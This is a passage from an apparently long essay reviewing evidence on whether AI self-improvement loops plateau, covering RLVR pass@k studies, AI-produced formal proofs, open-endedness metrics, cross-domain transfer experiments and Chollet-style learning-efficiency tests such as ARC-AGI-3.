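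To check for lucky answers, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 hardest solved problems had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On the AIME, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. These samples are tiny, and the judgments can be generous. One of the two solutions that the paper prints as correct uses the right formula but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then makes a second error of 100 that cancels the first.

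The programming results are more trustworthy, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. They show the same pattern, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

Sampling noise also causes errors when researchers list which problems a model gained or lost. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, a batch of 256 samples has a 40 percent chance of including a success. Nearly half the time, one of two batches from the same unchanged model will include a success and the other won't. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a standard RLVR method lost 6.3 percent of the problems the base model had solved and newly solved 5.4 percent. Some of both figures must be noise, and the net loss is small.

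Some reported crossovers may depend on very few problems. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Solving 20 and then 19 problems on a 30-problem benchmark such as AIME would give those pass@64 values, so the drop could be a single problem.

### Training that reaches new problems

Researchers at NVIDIA answered in 2025 with ProRL, which continues reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks and tries to keep the model from settling on a narrow set of answers too early. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain this, since it narrowed the range of problems that the model studied by Yue and colleagues could solve. The wider range of tasks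 and the measures against early settling are more likely explanations.

A falling pass@256 can also hide new abilities, because the score combines problems gained with problems lost. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked only problems that the base model had failed to solve. A fair number became solvable during ordinary RLVR, including some from a held-out benchmark. This suggests that training can add abilities, but a fresh batch of samples from the base model would solve some of these problems too. Researchers should resample both the base and trained models before crediting the training.

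A second experiment in the same study avoids this objection because it measures pass@256 over whole benchmarks. It updated the model only on problems with a given number of correct answers in eight attempts. Training only on problems with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training on easier ones could lower it. This is surprising because the model had no correct answers to imitate on those unsolved problems. One possible explanation is that penalizing wrong answers pushes the model toward answers it had not been trying.

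The model's earlier training also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the same checkpoints were first trained on written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made existing abilities more reliable. The paper suggests that the written solutions may have already taught the model most of what it would have learned from reinforcement learning. Still, 32 attempts are few, and the base model might catch up if given several hundred.

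Researchers can also disagree about whether the same results show new abilities. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints. Its pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and its pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, but the share of problems unsolved after 256 attempts fell by more than 40 percent, which is an expansion of ability by the usual definition. Their better evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. The probes detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well at every checkpoint, so training apparently did not make the model represent such mistakes more clearly.

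Ordinary RLVR thus seems mostly to make models more reliable, though some versions also enable them to solve a modest number of new problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, in which easier problems prepare the model for harder ones, can further expand the range of problems it can solve. To show that a loop keeps adding abilities, its developers would have to show that pass@k at large *k* rises from one round to the next on problems where guessing cannot succeed. They would also have to give the starting model at least as many attempts at the newly solved problems as the improved model gets.

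### Proofs that nobody had found

On long tasks, greater reliability becomes hard to distinguish from a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will complete it about once in seven attempts. Training has only made each step more reliable, but no practical amount of sampling from the earlier model would have produced the proof.

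The proofs AI systems produced in autumn 2026 are of this long kind. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, too, the permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computing the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* table takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows as a polynomial in *n*. The conjecture was that no polynomial number of these operations is enough to compute the permanent.

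The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) compares the two results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for some constant *c*, and OpenAI's gives the same expression with 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial *n*^*d* equals exp(*d* log *n*), so both minimums eventually exceed every polynomial.

Guessing or memorization cannot explain these proofs, because Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, verified them and there was no human proof to memorize. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic says an internal research model found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that staff helped with the presentation.

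The proof uses methods that humans developed. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes Anthropic's proof as using a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. An argument about matrix rank settles one, and diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field, settles the other. The proof arguably recombines existing ideas, as much of human mathematics does, but nobody had found this combination in 47 years.

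In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Lean certificates covered 42 percent, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. So they probably weren't selected from the luckiest of thousands of separate runs, although one agent can try many approaches within a run.

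These proofs don't show where the ability came from. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model" and gives an average cost equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but does not say how the company trained the model. Larger-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer search while answering could each have contributed. Aaronson thinks the two VP ≠ VNP proofs use similar techniques. If so, the ability may come from something the laboratories have in common, which could equally be their pretraining data or their training loops. Testing an earlier checkpoint on the same problems, with the same computing budget and access to Lean, would help identify the source.

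One model with fixed weights could also prove hundreds of theorems without improving. A sequence of results on one subject is better evidence of growing ability. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a research model raised the share of zeros proved to lie on that line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent in August 2026. Anthropic did not expect the model's techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. In October, OpenAI's release included a proof that none of these zeros lie beyond a certain distance from the line, which ruled out a quarter of the strip where they could be. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models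 in November to prove a generalized version of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

That is remarkable progress for about three months, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI development as a whole has plateaued in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about any particular loop, because the results came from different models at two companies, and developers may have changed the data, computing budget or training method between them.

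### Output that stays novel and learnable

Pass@k needs a fixed list of problems, whereas an open-ended loop would move on to problems that nobody had listed. Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed a definition for this case in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). It involves an observer who studies a system's output and tries to predict what comes next. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting the output of round *T* after studying everything up to round *t*. The system is open-ended if its output is

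- novel, meaning that for a fixed *t* the error keeps growing as *T* moves further into the future, and
- learnable, meaning that for a fixed *T* the error falls as the observer studies more of the earlier rounds.

One could test a loop this way by saving its output from every round and training a small, fixed language model on successively longer portions. An open-ended loop would give errors that follow a pattern like this invented one:

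| Rounds studied | Error on round 10 | Error on round 20 | Error on round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1 to 6 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 1 to 9 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The errors grow from left to right and shrink from top to bottom. If the loop repeated itself, the errors would stop growing from left to right. If it produced random text, studying more of it would not help, so the errors would not shrink from top to bottom. The learnable information gain that Wang and colleagues measured covers only novelty between neighboring rounds.

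Hughes and colleagues argue that the definition is objective once someone has chosen an observer, but that reasonable observers might disagree. An observer with a poor memory will find old material new, and a less capable one may be unable to learn from work that a more capable one would understand.

OpenAI's October results, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, show how much this matters. The conjecture concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions to optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years and called the proof's central construction "some alien craziness". Aaronson thought that almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human, but he was writing one day after the release, far too soon to conclude that people can't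 learn from them. Moshkovitz was already using another OpenAI model to extract the main claims, so models may be able to learn from a proof before mathematicians can. For a loop's own progress, it matters most whether the next version of the system can learn from the output. People must also be able to learn from it if they are to benefit from that progress or judge its worth.

A loop can also meet both conditions while staying in one small area, since novelty and learnability do not guarantee coverage, as Hughes and colleagues note. For example, a loop that invented ever subtler chess problems might meet both conditions forever without producing any geometry problems.

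### Counting what stays in use

Artificial life, the field that tries to create lifelike systems in software, had looked for a measure of open-endedness much earlier. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, set out to measure whether evolution keeps producing innovations that last. They attach a counter to each component of an evolving system, such as a genotype or a family of species, and add one for every time step in which the component exists. If *a_i*(*t*) is the counter of component *i* at time *t*, the main statistics are

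- diversity, *D*(*t*), the number of components present,
- mean cumulative activity, the sum of all the counters *a_i*(*t*) divided by *D*(*t*), and
- new activity, the sum of only those counters that have just passed a threshold *a*′, also divided by *D*(*t*).

For example, a system with four components aged 10, 8, 3 and 1 has a diversity of 4 and a mean activity of 5.5. If *a*′ is 3 and only the component aged 3 has just reached it, new activity is 3/4.

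The threshold separates useful innovations from ones that have survived by luck. Bedau and colleagues set it by running a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system with the same mutation rate and the same number and timing of births and deaths, but with parents chosen at random. Components in the shadow survive only by chance, so a counter is evidence of adaptation only if it is higher than is typical in the shadow.

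They distinguish three kinds of long-term behavior. In the first, there is no adaptive activity. In the second, new adaptations keep arriving but diversity is limited. In the third, new adaptations keep arriving and diversity grows without limit, so total activity does too. The fossil record of the last half-billion years is of the third kind. Echo, a simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate, was a promising candidate for the third kind, but its activity did not show the unbounded growth seen in the fossil record.

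Soon afterwards, Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, built a series of toy models, the last of which achieved unbounded activity. Maley called this an "underwhelming success" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics measure. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of open-endedness, but a system that fails it over a long run has probably reached a limit.

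For a self-improvement loop, the components could be the tools in an agent's library or the lemmas in a store of proofs. Counting how often later rounds use each component would be better than measuring its age, because a loop that never deletes anything fills up with old components whether or not they are any good. The shadow would be the same loop keeping changes at random, much like the null controls that Chen and colleagues looked for. A model that stores everything in its weights has no separate components, so researchers would have to sort its solutions into methods, and the result could depend heavily on how they sorted them.

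To pass, a loop would have to keep adding components that later rounds use more than the shadow's components, and the number in use would have to keep growing. OpenAI's October release contains some reuse of this kind, which Haase's closure condition requires. Leech and colleagues report that four other papers in the release cite its result on the zeros of the zeta function. They also report that its proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions, depends on two other new results in the release. A single release can't show whether the reuse will continue, so the measurement would have to cover one loop and its growing store of results over many rounds.

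## Transfer beyond the training domain

AM stalled partly because the rules Lenat had written for sets were of little use for numbers. A loop would have less of this problem if its gains carried over to tasks unlike those it trained on, so researchers often cite such transfer as evidence that a loop has learned something general.

The easiest kind of transfer is to new questions of the same type, which any held-out test measures. A model can also transfer to harder questions just by becoming more reliable at each step, in the same way that it can become able to complete a long proof. If its accuracy per step goes from 90 to 95 percent, its score rises from 73 to 86 percent on three-step puzzles and from 43 to 66 percent on eight-step puzzles.

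Transfer to another subject, such as from games to mathematics, may come from a general habit like working through cases one at a time, or from something as shallow as writing the answer where the grading program looks for it. To test transfer to another base model, researchers can move an improved prompt or harness to that model and see whether it still helps. If the loop changed the original model's weights, they have to rerun the whole procedure on the other model.

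A loop that has reached its plateau could still show all four kinds of transfer, because they describe gains it has already made. A lack of transfer doesn't imply a plateau either. AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go, but it kept getting better at chess for about 300,000 training steps. Transfer matters to the plateau mainly because a loop that gets better at problems beyond its training set may be able to train on those next, which would add to its supply of tasks. Measuring whether transfer keeps growing from round to round is therefore more informative than measuring it once at the end.

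### Training on small puzzles, testing on large ones

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, to test transfer to harder questions. If A says "B and I are both knaves", A must be a knave, because a knight could not say it. The statement is then false, so B is a knight. The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with two to eight. Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers, from 4 for two people to 256 for eight.

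The loop used no outside data. The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. If a large enough share of the verdicts agreed (60 percent in the standard setting), the answer was labeled good or bad accordingly. Training then made the good answers more probable relative to the bad ones. In a second version, the model also criticized and revised its answers. For comparison, Qi and colleagues ran the same training with labels based on the true answers. These are the average scores in percent after one round:

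| Model | Start | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

After training, the 12-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as an untrained 27-billion-parameter Gemma, which was included only as a reference. The smallest model barely improved, probably because it had almost no initial ability to build on. Guessing each person's identity at random would score 7.1 percent on this test.

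With revision, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model got 87 percent of the gain that true answers produced, and the 4-billion-parameter one got 72 percent. Qwen, a different base model, got only 16 percent, so the procedure still worked there, but most of its benefit did not carry over.

The gains extended to larger puzzles. On those with six to eight people, one round of self-judging raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 10.3 to 17.5 percent, and using true answers instead raised it to 21.4 percent. But the gains soon stopped growing. Qi and colleagues report overall scores of 40.7, 43.3 and 44.1 percent for three rounds, each the best of four settings for how many verdicts had to agree. The averages over the four settings are 39.6, 42.2 and 42.4 percent overall, and 16.6, 19.5 and 18.9 percent on the largest puzzles.

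Another experiment shows that the failure had moved to the evaluator. After the model had trained for two rounds on its own judgments, training it for one round on the same small puzzles with true answers raised its overall score from 43.3 to 52.6. The model could still learn from these puzzles and apply what it learned to larger ones, but its own judgments were no longer good enough to train on.

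Qi and colleagues conclude that the loop mostly sharpened existing abilities, because pass@32 stayed near 78 percent while pass@1 rose. This is weak evidence on these puzzles, since random guessing would reach a pass@32 of about 60 percent. Their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems whose answers are harder to guess, are more convincing. After three rounds of training on other reasoning problems, pass@1 rose from 75.8 to 78.3 percent, but pass@32 rose only from 93.8 to 94.0 percent.

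Training on those other problems, which came from a large mathematics and science collection, also tested transfer to another subject. It raised the 4-billion model's score on the knights-and-knaves puzzles by just 2.2 points, and Qwen's score fell by half a point.

### From games to mathematics

The best-known claim of transfer between subjects comes from *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on three games and tested them on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with three cards) and a negotiation over resources. One model plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. After each game, the winner's moves get a reward of 1 and the loser's get −1. Because going first may be an advantage, the training subtracts from each reward the running average for that role in that game.

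As a control, Liu and colleagues trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent:

| Model | Start | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
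| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play did better than imitation on all five models, so exposure to well-played games explains only part of the gain. A second control replaced the improving opponent with a fixed one, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model trained against it went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 percent, but gained less on the benchmarks than the self-play model did. After self-play, the 4-billion-parameter model also won an average of 36.1 percent of harder versions of the games, such as tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, compared with 18.4 percent after imitation and 11.0 percent before training.

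However, the games may have mainly brought out mathematical skill that the models already had. Kuhn poker alone took the 4-billion-parameter model to 43.4 percent, almost as high as all three games together, and a game with three cards seems unlikely to teach much mathematics. The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two already trained further to follow instructions or to reason gained 2.0 and 1.4.

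Liu and colleagues also report that SPIRAL's performance gains began to plateau after extended training, so a loop can transfer to another subject and still level off.

### Other explanations for a transfer gain

A model may score higher on a new subject even if it learned nothing in training that applies there. For example, it may have seen the test questions during pretraining, and the new training may make it better at recalling them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RLVR research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the problems in MATH-500 when given the first 60 percent of the text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8 percent. To control for this, researchers can test a model on problems created after it was trained. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) did this with newly generated calculation problems and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily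 when training rewarded correct answers, but not when it rewarded random or incorrect ones.

Formatting is another possibility. RLVR on mathematics usually teaches a model to put its final answer in `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that the grading program can easily find. A base model may write "The correct answer is B" and get no credit from a program that looks only in the box. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much this matters when models trained on mathematics take multiple-choice tests in other subjects. Lyu graded the same stored answers twice, first with programs copied from public code and then with one that accepts any clearly stated answer, boxed or not.

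Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLVR, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public grading programs and 4.0 with the more flexible one, so 82 percent of the apparent transfer was a change of format. When language models read a sample of the answers in place of the flexible program, the share was 77 percent. It was only about 2 percent for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked to. The result also depends on the grading program. On one set of answers, the gain was 30.6 points with two programs that read only the box and 1.0 with another that also picks up letters in the text.

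Regrading stored answers takes little effort and no new training, so there is little reason to skip it. It would be especially useful for SPIRAL, where Octothinker's largest gain, 18.5 points, was on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. SPIRAL also gave the base models worked examples in the prompt but tested the trained models without any, so the test conditions differed.

Longer answers can also raise scores, because models often do better when they write out more of their reasoning. In one SPIRAL run without the role averages, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 percent. Researchers can test this explanation by comparing the models at equal length. For instance, they can let the base model make several short attempts and vote, using as many tokens in total as the trained model uses for one answer. Liu and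 colleagues did not make such a comparison. With the full method, the reasoning stayed between 1,300 and 1,500 characters during training, which is some evidence against length as the explanation.

### Training on random rewards

Researchers can test whether training merely brings out existing skill by replacing the reward with a coin toss. The model gets the same number of updates on the same kind of problems, but the reward contains no information about which answers are right. If its score rises nearly as much as with real rewards, most of the gain did not depend on that information.

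*Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models trained the same way improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, a newer test.

Random rewards should make the average update zero, for the same reason that training on unselected text does, and researchers disagree about why they sometimes help. One possible explanation is clipping, which limits how far a single update can change an answer's probability and may favor answers that were already likely. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues instead that the training triggers recall of memorized answers. Differences between the experiments may explain some of the disagreement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that one study left out the usual instruction to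 box the answer, which can substantially change the starting score of Qwen's mathematics models.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains on synthetic arithmetic problems, so memorization can't be the whole explanation. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The difference must come from the checkpoints themselves.

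In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. One run raised a checkpoint's score on real held-out problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent when an instruction to solve a math problem came before the tokens. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23 percent. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any arithmetic, so the model must already have had the skill.

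These gains vary widely between runs. In one setting, the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5 to 80 percent, while the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. A single random-reward run is therefore a poor control, and researchers should compare averages over several runs. This variation may also explain part of the conflict with *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which found that random rewards produced small, unstable improvements at best.

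Liu and colleagues did not run this control for SPIRAL. As evidence that random rewards do not explain their gains, they cite a run in which training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. But a model playing a random opponent still earns its rewards by playing well. A proper control would keep the self-play games and decide the winner by coin toss. Much better results with real rewards would show only that the results of the games mattered. Real rewards, like random ones, can bring out existing skill, and can do so more efficiently, so a claim of new ability would still need a test with many attempts per problem.

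### From programming to web research

*AREX-2* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that improving an answer takes the same skill in every field: noticing what is wrong with a solution, revising it and carrying on after a failed attempt. If so, a model could learn this skill in fields where feedback is plentiful and use it in fields where there is none.

They built tasks from machine learning code and programming contests, each with a program that scores solutions. A teacher agent worked on each task for many rounds, often for hours. They kept a whole record if its final score was high, including the failed attempts, but trained the model only on the steps that made progress. The model, Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters, also trained on the web-research data used for an earlier system called AREX. None of the new tasks was a research question. These are the research scores in percent:

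| Test | AREX, 4 billion | AREX, 122 billion | AREX-2, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 70.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions | 40.6 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | 81.6 | 85.4 | 92.2 |
| DeepSearchQA | 78.5 | 89.9 | 93.8 |

AREX-2 also needed fewer steps. On BrowseComp, where it got no feedback on whether its answers were right, its score rose from 64.8 percent with an average of 47 model calls per question to 84.0 percent with 143. At about 140 calls, it was more than 12 points ahead of the larger AREX. Since this comparison is at equal calls, AREX-2 is unlikely to have done better just by working longer.

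The comparison lacks the most important control, the same Qwen3.8 model trained on the old research data alone. AREX-2 and the earlier systems differ in their starting model as well as their training data, so a better starting model could account for some or all of the improvement. Qian and colleagues did separate the causes on MLE-bench Lite, a set of machine learning competitions, but that is one of the fields AREX-2 trained on. Written guidance and extra rounds raised the untrained model's score there from 28.8 to 68.2 percent, and training added another 13.6 points.

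The two fields also overlap. The teacher agent searched for papers and documentation while working on the programming tasks, so its records contain some practice at research. Because AREX-2 was trained on a teacher's records, it is not yet a self-improvement loop in which each round builds on the last. Qian and colleagues name training on the model's own records as a next step.

### One method on several benchmarks

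Transfer can also fail at the level of the method. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, argue that researchers typically report self-improving agents on the one benchmark where their method helps. They do not count how often this happens, but they show why it would mislead. They reimplemented several methods that leave a model's weights alone and improve the notes or instructions in its prompt, and ran them on the same benchmarks:

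| Benchmark | ReAct (no added notes) | GEPA | AWM | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | RSEA (their own method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 65.4% | 66.9% | 70.7% | 69.3% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 41.7% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.460 | 0.453 | 0.136 | 0.437 |

Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes as it works, had the highest score on ALFWorld and by far the lowest on WebShop, so the ALFWorld results alone would have made it look like the best method. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. On τ-bench, for instance, AWM solved 31 of 60 tasks and ReAct solved 25, in a single run. On a fourth benchmark, GAIA, RSEA solved four of 30 tasks and ReAct solved five.

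The agents used a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and a 30-billion-parameter model elsewhere, so a method's failure to transfer could be due to the new tasks, the new model or both. Each method also wrote new notes for each benchmark. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether notes from one benchmark help on another, or whether an improver gets better at improving systems in new fields.

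RSEA avoids Dynamic Cheatsheet's collapse by using new notes in the final test only if they raise the score on separate validation tasks. On WebShop, no candidate notes passed this check, so the final agent had none and performed about as well as ReAct. The check prevented harm there but produced no improvement. On ALFWorld, where the notes helped, the check made little difference. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the method without separate validation tasks, the notes it chose scored 100 percent on the tasks used to choose them and 66.7 percent on the test, compared with 67.3 percent for notes chosen the usual way.

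## Learning new skills from less experience

A transfer test measures how well a system does in a new subject before practicing it. Two systems with the same transfer score may need very different amounts of practice to get good at the subject. A loop that keeps moving into new subjects has to learn each one, so its learning speed affects how far it gets before it runs out of time, data or money.

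### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying prior knowledge or practice. They can write expert rules into a chess program or have it play millions of games, and either way the program may play superbly but be unable to learn anything else. Chollet proposed measuring *skill-acquisition efficiency* instead, meaning how much skill at an unfamiliar task a system gains per unit of experience, given what it already knew.

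For each task, he sets a passing mark and considers the possible courses of practice *C* that would bring the system up to it. In simplified notation, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ *w* × Σ *q_C* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ],

where the sum runs over the courses of practice. The terms are:

- *w*, a weight for how much the task and its passing mark matter
- *q_C*, the probability of the course of practice *C*
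- *GD*, the generalization difficulty, which is the share of the solution that the system still has to work out for itself, given its starting knowledge and the best short program that fits the practice examples
- *P*, the priors, which are the share of the solution already present in the system at the start
- *E*, the experience, which is the share that practice supplies. Only relevant information that is new to the system counts, so repeating a learned example adds nothing.

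Chollet measures all three shares against the length of the shortest program that reaches the passing mark. Suppose that program is 100 bits long. A system that starts with 30 of those bits, gets 30 from practice and works out the other 40 scores 0.4 / (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.67. If it needs 50 bits from practice, only 20 are left to work out, and it scores 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 0.25. It also scores 0.25 if its developers build in 60 bits and it gets 20 from practice. Built-in knowledge and practice count equally against the score, so a loop that fills a system with knowledge about a task can lower its score while raising its skill.

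### Comparing learning curves before and after

To apply the idea to a loop, researchers can save the system's weights, harness and stored notes before the first round and again after many rounds. With the loop switched off, each version then learns the same unfamiliar tasks from its own attempts, and the researchers record its score at regular intervals. If learning a task involves training the weights, both versions should use the same training procedure, because whether the loop improved that procedure is a separate question. People who had no part in the loop should create the tasks after the last round, because the later version might otherwise have practiced something similar.

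Suppose the original version starts with a score of 20 percent and its error rate halves every 100 episodes (complete attempts), so it reaches a passing score of 80 percent after 200 episodes. Loop A raises the starting score to 54 percent but leaves the halving time at 100 episodes. Loop B keeps the starting score at 20 percent and cuts the halving time to 60 episodes.

| Episodes of practice | Original | After loop A | After loop B |
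|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 54% | 20% |
| 60 | 47% | 70% | 60% |
| 120 | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 200 | 80% | 89% | 92% |

Both loops cut the practice needed from 200 episodes to 120, but only loop B made the system learn faster. In a subject where loop A's extra knowledge doesn't help, its system would need 200 episodes again. The number of episodes needed to pass therefore isn't enough to show faster learning. Researchers should publish the full learning curves and include some tasks on which both versions start from the same score.

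The comparison also needs a fair number of tasks, because some are much harder to learn than others. Suppose the natural logarithm of the ratio of practice episodes the two versions need has a standard deviation of 0.8 across tasks. With 40 tasks, the average has a standard error of 0.13. A cut from 200 episodes to 120 changes the logarithm by 0.51, or four standard errors, but a cut from 200 to 180 changes it by less than one standard error.

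A test for a plateau would need frozen versions from several rounds, because a single comparison can't show that learning speed is still rising. Even then, any fixed kind of task requires some minimum amount of practice. Even a clever player has to try the controls of an unfamiliar game to find out what they do. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement, but the loop may have to keep getting more efficient to reach them with a fixed amount of practice. If each level of difficulty takes twice as much practice as the one before, cutting the practice needed by 40 percent lets the loop go only about 0.7 levels further (log₂(1/0.6) = 0.74).

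### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published a set of puzzles with his definition, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new one. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, to limit the role of priors. Each has its own rule and only a handful of examples, which limits experience. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with longer chains of reasoning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Chollet co-founded the foundation, a nonprofit that runs the tests.

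Static puzzles present all their examples at once, so they produce no learning curve. ARC-AGI-3, an interactive benchmark that the foundation released in March 2026, does produce one. It consists of 135 games on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colors. The player has up to five keys, an undo and a way to select a cell, but no instructions or stated goal. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones.

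*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, equates learning efficiency on these games with action efficiency. The score for a level is

(*h* / *a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the median number among people who completed the level. An agent that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. A cap limits the credit for beating the human number. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15.

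These weights make the score a less direct measure of learning. An agent that takes four times as many actions as people on the first of five levels, then matches them on the rest, gets 94 percent for the game, even though much of its exploration may have happened on that first level. The foundation also stops an agent after five times the human number of actions, so a very slow learner looks the same as one that would never learn. For a before-and-after test, researchers should compare the raw action counts and allow many more actions.

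The human baseline comes from 458 people, each of whom saw a game only once. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Its figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. Because *h* counts only people who completed the level, an agent that scores 100 percent does much better than a typical member of the public.

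### From under 1 percent to 100

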